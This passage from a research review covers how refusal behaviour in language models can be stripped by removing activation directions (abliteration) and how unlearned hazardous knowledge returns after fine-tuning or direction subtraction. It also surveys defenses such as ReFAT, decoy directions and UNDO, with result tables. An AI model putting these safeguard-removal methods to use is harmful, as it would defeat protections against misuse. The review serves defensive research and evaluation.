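For the same reason, the edit cannot give a model knowledge it never learned. But researchers have used a similar edit to recover some supposedly unlearned knowledge that had only been suppressed.

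### More than one direction

Later studies dispute the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimization method to search for other directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every direction that can be built from a few basic ones without subtracting any:

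r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

Here the b's are basic directions at right angles to one another, and each λ sets how much of its direction goes into the mixture. If n is 1, the cone is the single direction of the original account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because it is incomplete, or because the model can't do what it asks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 such categories of refusal. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, producing more refusals of harmful requests but also more refusals of harmless ones.

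Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate processes. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different points in the prompt. Some attacks suppressed the refusal but not the internal signal of harmfulness.

These findings weaken the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They have little effect on the attack, because removing one well-chosen direction is often enough in practice, even if others exist. They matter more for defenders, because if several directions can control refusal, protecting one does not necessarily protect the others.

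### Edited models in 2026

By 2026 the edit, which practitioners call abliteration, no longer required much expertise. The Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, though the article does not assess how accurate or useful the answers were.

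Google told the newspaper that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The developer of one tool claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his own count, users had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software, and people had downloaded these 13 million times.

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR on WXXI News, gives a broader count of models altered in this way. Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, listed over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, found more of them on the site than models whose safeguards people had removed by other methods. The count shows how many altered models are available, not how often they are misused, and it can include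 many versions of the same original. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research.

Once someone has uploaded an edited model, other users can download it instead of performing the edit themselves. A defense that makes the edit slower or more expensive therefore helps only if it deters everyone who might share the result.

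### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A developer can try to prepare a model for the edit before releasing it. Yu and colleagues proposed ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, which simulates the edit during refusal training. In some training passes, the program suppresses the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request, and the training still rewards a refusal. The model then has to base its refusal on other features of the request. The objective has three parts:

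loss = p × L(refusal, direction suppressed) + (1 − p) × L(refusal, activations unchanged) + L(helpful answer to a harmless request)

L is the usual fine-tuning loss, and p is the share of harmful requests for which the program suppresses the direction. The last term discourages the model from refusing everything. The direction moves as the weights change, so the program re-estimates it every few steps. This adds only about half as many forward passes (runs of the model without a weight update) as ordinary refusal training uses, whereas one rival method that searches for attack prompts adds more than a thousand times as many.

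The table shows the attack success rates that Yu and colleagues measured. "Extra refusal training" means training on the same requests and refusals without suppressing the direction.

| Model | Original, before edit | Original, after edit | Extra refusal training, after edit | ReFAT, before edit | ReFAT, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 85.6% | 70.0% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
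| Gemma-7B | 28.7% | 92.8% | 44.2% | 5.2% | 18.8% |

After the edit, the Llama model trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers no more often than the original model did without any attack. ReFAT protected Mistral and Gemma less well, and the edit still roughly quadrupled their low starting rates of harmful answers. For Llama and Mistral, extra refusal training alone helped little, so most of the improvement came from simulating the edit during training. For Gemma, extra refusal training alone lowered the rate after the edit from 92.8% to 44.2%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. With three other methods of training against attacks, the edited models gave harmful answers 36.5% to 67.2% of the time.

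General ability barely changed. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points for Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 for Gemma. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%, but extra refusal training had the same effect.

Sample replies suggest that ReFAT also reduced the model's dependence on its opening words. After the edit, the ReFAT version of Llama sometimes began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined, while the original went on to give a harmful answer. Some automatically generated prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, still got past ReFAT by steering the model into Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of language in the requests they used to estimate the direction.

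ReFAT did not protect Llama-3-8B-Instruct against fine-tuning in TamperBench, where Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of the model. After malicious attacks, ReFAT and three of the other defended versions had refusal rates of roughly 9% to 13%, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

The two sets of results are compatible because TamperBench's nine attacks do not include the direction edit. ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when one signal is missing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples rewards compliance directly and can change whatever other signals the refusals now depend on. Anyone with the weights can choose either attack, so blocking the edit mainly pushes attackers back to fine-tuning, which takes more preparation but is still cheap.

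### Spreading or hiding the refusal signal

Other defenses try to make the direction less useful to an attacker. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models on longer refusals to spread the refusal signal over many tokens and several dimensions. The edit lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, in one case to 13.6%, but the defended models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The defended models also lost more general ability under the edit than ordinary models did, and none remained fully coherent.

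*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) interferes with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction instead. It repurposes neurons that contribute little to the model so that they produce a large, irrelevant signal on harmful requests. The attacker's estimate then points mostly toward this decoy, and the edit removes the decoy instead of the refusal signal. Installing it requires no fine-tuning. However, an attacker who knows about the decoy can estimate the direction again, which restored attack success to 0.65 according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on deceptive defenses.

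*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) also disguises the signal, with smaller gains. After the edit, the defended Llama-3-8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended model. The gain for Gemma-2-9B was 14.70 points, but the share of harmful outputs stayed about the same and general ability suffered more. The harmful-output rate is the more informative measure here, because an extra refusal adds little if it replaces a reply that would have been useless anyway.

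*INSEP* (2026) compares seven defenses against five attacks and identifies a weakness common to earlier methods. They harden a model against one estimated direction but leave its activations on harmful and harmless requests easy to separate, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from the defended model. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model to divert its activations on harmful text away from their original course. One form of it withstood removal of a single standard direction but not an attack that estimated a new one. *INSEP* proposes training that makes the two kinds of request harder to separate along the direction an attacker would estimate. The model must still distinguish them to refuse one and answer the other, so the defense works only if subtracting the estimated direction does not remove that distinction.

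## Unlearned knowledge that returns after fine-tuning

Unlearning is a second defense if an attacker removes a model's refusals. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test in 2024, is a useful case because several research groups have tried to undo it.

### How RMU works

RMU does not train a model to give different answers. It distorts the activations that the model computes when it processes hazardous text. The training needs two collections of text. For biosecurity, the forget set consists of research papers that Li and colleagues had used to write the WMDP questions. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss has a part for each:

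loss = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless text

Here h(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer for token t, in the model under training (new) or in a frozen copy of the original (old). The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The direction u is chosen at random and kept fixed during training, c sets how far the activations should move along u, and α weights the second part.

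Suppose a model has only two activations per token. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target for hazardous text is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the first part of the loss. A harmless token whose activations have drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 2) adds 1 to the second part. Training lowers the loss by moving the hazardous token's activations toward (6, 8) and the harmless token's back to (3, 1). The later layers cannot use the distorted activations, so the model fails at questions on hazardous subjects.

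Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. The table gives their scores before and after RMU. MT-Bench is a conversation test in which another model grades the responses out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
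| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general ability hardly changed. Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. One of them lowered the biosecurity score only to 50.2% and also reduced the MMLU score to 40.7%.

RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only slightly, but it caused larger losses in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge it targeted. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security, though only from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology. RMU had therefore blocked harmless introductory virology as thoroughly as hazardous virology.

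Two tests suggested that the knowledge was really gone. At every layer, simple probes trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer hazardous questions, one from each subject. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps but failed on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

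RMU changes the weights of only three layers, and "The WMDP Benchmark", the paper that introduced it, says that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In the paper's experiment, an unlearned model's WMDP score recovered after fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set. The paper treats this as outside RMU's purpose, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before it gives users access to the model. It leaves relearning in open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

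When a model regains knowledge after fine-tuning on the forget set, the knowledge may have survived unlearning, or fine-tuning may have taught it again, since the forget set contains the material the model was supposed to lose. An attack can distinguish these possibilities only if its training text lacks the answers.

### Recovery from text that lacks the answers

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes two kinds of text that an attacker might use to retrain a model after unlearning. The first is part of the unlearned data, which the attacker uses to recover the rest. With TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, the attacker retrains the model on some of an author's books and then asks about the others. The second is harmless public text loosely related to the unlearned subject. Both kinds may share keywords with the test questions, but neither is likely to contain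 enough to answer them. The paper reports that the harmless text can still lead a model to relearn toxic knowledge.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) made a fuller comparison in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacking three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. They trained the second with a retain term and negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the correct answers to hazardous questions. They trained the third to refuse questions on the same subjects, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more probable and a rejected one less so.

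All three scored below 30% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A model that refuses every question could score low even if it still had the knowledge, so the researchers ignored what the models wrote and counted whichever of the four options had the highest probability as the answer.

They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from a general biology collection. Li and colleagues had left the papers used to write the WMDP questions out of this collection and had screened it for hazardous keywords. Thirty training steps raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. All three models regained their full hazardous knowledge with 1,000 examples from the same collection.

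The table shows these results beside those of five other attacks. The percentage in parentheses is the recovered fraction, calculated with 64.4% as the undefended score.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general biology examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
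| Suppressing one direction per layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Adding optimized text before the question | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

Ten examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, and these examples were chosen to exclude those subjects, so the RMU model must have kept most of the knowledge in its weights.

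### Subtracting the distortion

The attack that suppresses a direction, adapted from the edit that removes refusals, gives even clearer evidence because it involves no training. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues measured the difference between the original and protected models' average activations on hazardous questions, then suppressed that difference while the protected model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model.

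The edit works so well because RMU's forget loss pushes the activations for every hazardous text toward the same fixed target. The distortion therefore lies largely along one known line, and an attacker can subtract it. This leaves activations close to the originals, which the later layers can process as before because RMU never altered those layers. Łucki and colleagues also observed that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations for all the tokens that follow. The optimized text in the table avoids triggering this distortion by keeping the model from detecting the concept.

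This also explains the seemingly reassuring results of the two tests. The probes read the activations after RMU had distorted them, so they could not detect the knowledge still in the weights. The automated search follows small changes in the model's predictions, which RMU's noise obscures. After a few modifications, the search found text that raised the score to 53.9%.

The edit was less effective on the NPO model, restoring less than half of the lost score and cutting MMLU from 52.1% to 45.6%. This suggests that NPO's changes do not lie along a single direction and that subtracting one direction damages other abilities. The attacker also needs the original model for comparison, and a developer might never release it. However, the attacker can instead use a copy whose protection has been fine-tuned away, and Łucki and colleagues devised a variant that needs neither model.

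A model can regain its multiple-choice score without becoming a usable assistant again. RMU models write gibberish on hazardous subjects, and some of the optimized texts that restored most of the WMDP score left the model unable to hold a conversation. Others restored conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. These failures are hardly evidence that the knowledge was removed rather than suppressed, since the model can only score well if it still has the information. They greatly affect how much practical help an attacker gets from the attacks that need the fewest resources.

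### Wikipedia text is enough for some methods

Unlearning methods have changed since 2024, so the weakness might have been peculiar to RMU. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced a method that works quite differently and then attacked it along with two others. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights in a few large steps. Each step has the form

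new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹g

The vector g is the change in the weights that most quickly makes the forget set less probable. The matrix G measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set, and η sets the step size. Suppose a model has two weights, g is (1, 1), and predictions on the retain set are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. Multiplying g by G⁻¹ gives (0.01, 1), so the step changes mostly the second weight, which affects those predictions much less.

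The method did well when judged by its effect on users. It lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as low as RMU did. It also changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions less than RMU did, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU.

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the K-FADE model, an RMU model and a model unlearned with ELM, a method that steers replies on hazardous subjects toward harmless text. Each attack ran for 200 steps of eight examples. The attacks used three kinds of text: a small part of the biosecurity forget set, harmless biology and virology papers, and Wikitext. They restored nearly all of the biosecurity performance. The RMU and ELM models returned to their original scores even after training on Wikitext alone.

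RMU uses Wikitext to preserve a model's general ability, and Wikitext has almost no overlap with the hazardous material, so fine-tuning on it cannot be reteaching the removed knowledge. More probably, RMU's distortion depends on a precise adjustment of a few layers, and almost any further training disrupts it. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions similarly weakens refusal training, although those losses were mostly partial.

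K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikitext better than the other two methods did, but not fine-tuning on the biology papers. McKinney and colleagues say that it does not defend open-weight models. It can still help a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. The company can compute the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then add that difference again after a customer's fine-tuning. This lowered the hazardous score again, even for models that had just trained on the forget set. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to add the difference.

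*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) similarly concludes, from a broader range of models, that even defenses designed to withstand tampering "can be easily undone". Łucki and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study attacked eight methods of removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. The study's team also published 64 models for research into why some methods suppress an ability more firmly than others.

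### The held-out facts test

The speed of relearning is hard to interpret without a control model that never had the knowledge, and researchers rarely have one. Some defenses also work by slowing fine-tuning, which would make suppressed knowledge look removed. Deeb and Roger designed a test that does not depend on speed.

The researchers start with a set of unrelated facts that a model has learned, so that knowing all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. They apply unlearning to the whole set, then split it at random into two parts, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T, and the researchers measure its accuracy on V.

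Suppose a model is tested on 500 facts about the years of events, using one four-option question per fact. The original model answers 80 of 100 held-out questions correctly, and unlearning lowers this to 25, the score expected from guessing. An attacker then trains the model on the other 400 facts, and it answers 75 of the held-out questions correctly. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so a model that had never known any of the 500 facts would still get about 25 right after the same training. The additional 50 correct answers must come from information that unlearning left in the weights.

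The attack used only the unlearned weights and the facts in T. The facts in T cannot supply the answers in V, so those answers came from the weights. In terms of the definition of removal given earlier, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the true answers was still above zero. Training on T only made the model output information still stored in its weights, and this carried over to V because the same unlearning had suppressed both.

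A low score on V would be harder to interpret, because the information might be gone or the attacker might have used the wrong method to recover it. The test can therefore prove that the information was suppressed, but a low score only makes it more plausible that the information was removed.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama-3-8B, with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that shared information. Each set had five parts of 157 questions. The attacker trained on four parts (628 questions), and the fifth served as V. For MMLU, the parts were groups of subjects with little in common, so the facts in V came from different fields than the training facts.

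They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (training that makes the forget set less probable while preserving the retain set), and training on wrong answers. To keep the models useful, they set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original value. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the models, so that a method could not appear to work just by impairing answers in one format.

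RMU and gradient difference lowered the models' accuracy on the unlearned facts more than training on wrong answers did. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned to near its original level. For every method, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

That figure is a Recovery Rate, which does not account for the unlearned model's score before fine-tuning. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 30%, a Recovery Rate of 88% would mean a final score of 57.2%, so the model would have regained 78% of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy on V, which slightly exaggerates the result. With two runs of 157 questions each, chance moves a score by around three points, so the exaggeration is probably small compared with the recovery.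 Even on a cautious reading, most of the supposedly removed information was still there.

The remaining gap could mean that unlearning destroyed part of the information or that a better attack would have recovered more. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger invented names with random years of birth, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied unlearning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts learned in fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU also add their facts by fine-tuning, so a good result on them may be only weak evidence that unlearning works on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

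The facts in V returned together after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data did not include them, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts. A low WMDP score is therefore poor evidence that an unlearned model with public weights lacks the knowledge.

### Whether unlearning differs from refusal training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training" because the two share several weaknesses. Both depend on particular directions in the activations and on a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning quickly undoes both, even on data without the hazardous content, and short texts can disable either protection for many questions at once. If they are right, a developer who releases an unlearned model has added a second protection with the same weaknesses as safety training, and the model has lost some of its knowledge of virology.

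Deeb and Roger found much the same weakness, but they focus on arguing that removing information gives a stronger guarantee than making it hard to reach, because whatever stays in the weights remains open to better prompts and more fine-tuning. Under their test, developers should aim for the unlearning method that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the strongest possible attack using T. The two positions are compatible, because the first describes the methods that existed in 2024 and Deeb and Roger's describes what a better method would have to achieve.

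The claim that unlearning is equivalent to refusal training rests partly on an unusual example of refusal training. The refusal-trained model scored 27.9% on the biosecurity questions, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had Meta's ordinary refusal training, scored 70.5%. The difference comes from the training data. Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the hazardous papers, in the same format as WMDP, and used the correct option as the rejected reply. This taught the model to refuse, but it also directly lowered the probability of the right answers, which is close to what NPO does with the same questions. The experiment shows that RMU and NPO resemble narrow training against giving certain answers more than they resemble general refusal training.

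The results also depend on what the attacker trains on. The ten "unrelated" examples in the 2024 experiment were still about biology, though unrelated to the test questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies unlearning methods similar to RMU, reports full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the forget set or related to it, and no recovery after fine-tuning on irrelevant samples. K-FADE's resistance to fine-tuning on Wikitext is consistent with this. This pattern suggests that unlearning may do more than superficially hide intact knowledge, since one might expect any training to undo a superficial change.

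This evidence weakens the claim less than it first appears to. Removing refusals also depends on the attacker's data, since harmful examples remove them far more efficiently than harmless ones. Unlearning would be different if recovering the knowledge required text that contains the missing facts, but the related text that works does not contain them. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that attacks aimed at biology restored some knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology papers do not teach.

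An attack can also fail because the attacker chose poor settings. Li and colleagues found it difficult to fine-tune the unlearned Zephyr on raw text and switched to its base model, yet Łucki and colleagues succeeded with ten examples, and McKinney and colleagues restored the model in 200 steps. Deeb and Roger searched over learning rates for this reason. McKinney and colleagues report one setting for all their attacks, so it is unclear whether K-FADE would still resist fine-tuning on Wikitext after a thorough search over settings.

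NPO provides the best evidence for a real difference. It resisted almost every attack in the table better than the other two methods, which Łucki and colleagues described as "signs of deep unlearning", though it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. The advantage shrinks as the attacker's data grow. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy after NPO was 26%, and fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%, close to the score of a model without any unlearning. Those samples may have taught the model some of the answers directly. The 1,000 general biology examples in the 2024 experiment could not have done so, yet fine-tuning on them restored the NPO model's knowledge as completely as that of the other models.

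## Unlearning methods designed to survive relearning

Because fine-tuning undoes methods such as RMU, researchers have designed other methods specifically to resist relearning. Some researchers aim only to slow the attacker. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes training that flattens the loss on harmful data around the published weights, so that each fine-tuning step makes little progress. This defense could work even if the model still had all the knowledge. Other researchers try to remove the knowledge itself, but they disagree about whether this requires a large change to the weights, a change to particular weights or a largely new set of weights.

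### Forgotten pictures that return

To get a control that never had the knowledge, researchers would have to repeat a large language model's pretraining. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *From Dormant to Deleted* by studying small image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of several classes. Their main classifier has about 11 million weights and trains in about three hours on one graphics processor.

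In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 airplane pictures from a public collection of 50,000 small training images. The researchers chose the least typical airplanes because a classifier recognizes an ordinary airplane whether or not it trained on that picture. A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures labeled just under half of them correctly, so perfect removal should produce the same score.

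Several unlearning methods came close to that score. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. With three of the methods, including a version of circuit breaking, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set cannot have taught the classifiers to recognize these airplanes, and the information must have survived unlearning.

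A common privacy test gave no sign of this failure. The test is used to judge from a model's predictions whether a picture was in the training data, and 50% accuracy is chance level. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB, one of the three methods that failed.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the failures by how little unlearning had moved the weights. They measure the movement as

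distance = √Σ(new weight − old weight)²

The distance a model moves during unlearning is the straight-line distance between its old and new weights, so a model whose two weights go from (1, 2) to (4, 6) has moved 5. The three methods that failed most clearly had barely moved the classifier. Methods that moved it further, such as long fine-tuning on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, resisted relearning better. The proposed explanation is that a little more training can restore the old weights if the new ones are still close to them.

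The researchers also mixed the weights of the original and unlearned classifiers in varying proportions. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained classifier, but there was no such barrier between the original and the SCRUB classifier. How far the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than whether there was a barrier, because one method that created a barrier without moving the weights far resisted less well.

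Two defenses follow from this account. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set with an added loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. After one pass of fine-tuning, Weight Distortion left accuracy on the forgotten pictures at 43.5%, and the retain-set attack raised it only to 61.1%. Weight Dist Reg needed 100 passes to reach a similar result, with 66.1% accuracy after the attack. With ten passes, the attack raised accuracy to 99.3%.

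The methods that resisted relearning best generally had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. After the attack, the Weight Distortion classifier labeled 90.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with about 94% for a classifier that unlearning had hardly changed. Weight Dist Reg, the most resistant method on the main classifier, failed on a classifier with about twice as many weights when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the same settings. They ran all these attacks on their own defenses.

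Unlearning 500 memorized pictures is also very different from unlearning a subject such as virology. The researchers chose pictures because they give the forget set an exact boundary, whereas no clear line separates hazardous biology from the rest of biology.

### Which weights change

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, August 2026) tested the distance account on language models and found it a poor guide to robustness. Enough random noise will move any model far from its original weights and destroy all its knowledge. That model would score as highly robust on a measure based on distance alone.

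One proposal is that unlearning should change the weights that matter for the forgotten subject and spare the others. Each weight in a layer multiplies one input, and fine-tuning changes the weight in proportion to how active that input is on the training text. If an input is active only on the forgotten subject, fine-tuning on retain data barely changes the weights that multiply it, so the effects of unlearning on those weights persist. The argument is weaker when the attacker has some of the forget set, because that text activates the same inputs.

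Their predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), scores this without running an attack:

F = |w| × (activity on forget data / activity on retain data)

R = |w| × (activity on retain data / activity on forget data)

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Here w is a weight before unlearning and D is the square of its change. The cosine compares two lists with one entry per weight. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no weight has a nonzero entry in both. Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has activity 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second's has activity 1 on forget data and 4 on retain data. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). FRAG is about 0.94 if unlearning changes only the first weight, and 0 if it changes both equally, however large the change.

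Forget-retain pruning (FRP), an unlearning method based on the same idea, sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Chen and colleagues compared it with other methods on TOFU, the questions about invented authors, using attacks with three kinds of training data. The table shows results for a Llama model with about a billion weights, averaged over three sizes of forget set. The last four columns give extraction strength, which measures from 0 to 1 how readily the model reproduces the forgotten answers. Selective pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons.

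| Method | Distance | Usefulness before attack | Before attack | Retain data | Forget data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | – | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| FRP, sparing retain weights | 81.4 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |
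| FRP, ignoring retain weights | 111.5 | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The combined attack raised the control's score (first row) by only 0.007, so nearly all of RMU's rise from 0.105 to 0.742 is recovery rather than new learning.

The choice of attack data can change whether a method appears robust. On a model with about 3 billion parameters, RMU's score rose from 0.054 to 0.123 after training on retain data alone, to 0.139 after training on forget data alone, and to 0.755 after training on both. A developer who tested only the first two attacks would have thought the model fairly robust.

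Across 30 unlearned models that were still usable, the rank correlation with the amount recovered under the combined attack was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance (−1 would be a perfect prediction). Without the FRP models, which Chen and colleagues had built on the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. This supports their criticism of distance, but FRAG mainly separates pruning from methods that change all the weights slightly. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it ranks the latter methods only coarsely.

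FRP also makes the model less useful. It lowered the MMLU score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.8% to 66.8%. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, which is still far above guessing. Training on retain data alone, the attack for which the theory predicts the most resistance, did not raise it again. Chen and colleagues ran the attacks on FRP themselves. Their test of distance as a predictor was independent, but they did not retest Weight Distortion or Weight Dist Reg.

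### Distilling into damaged weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an extreme case, a model that behaved as if unlearning had been perfect.

Researchers pretrained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the first model to reproduce the second's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

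Training one model to reproduce another's predictions is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and distilling afterward. The new model then learns what the unlearned model does but does not inherit the weights in which the knowledge is hidden. Starting from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so they also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which has three steps:

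1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Make a copy of the result and damage all its weights.
3. Distill the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained task, or has used the pretraining data once.

The damage follows the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

α determines how much of the old model is kept, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. When α and β are both 1, the noise replaces the old weights entirely.

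Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining required. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data because the distillation uses unlabeled text.

The attacks fine-tuned the model directly on the forgotten skill for up to 500 steps. The attacker had up to 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic and used the most effective of nine learning rates, according to the team's summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, and the discussion below it. Even the model that had never trained on multiplication and division reached 50% accuracy under this attack. A defense can do no better than such a model, so an unlearned model counts as resistant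 if it relearns the skill about as slowly.

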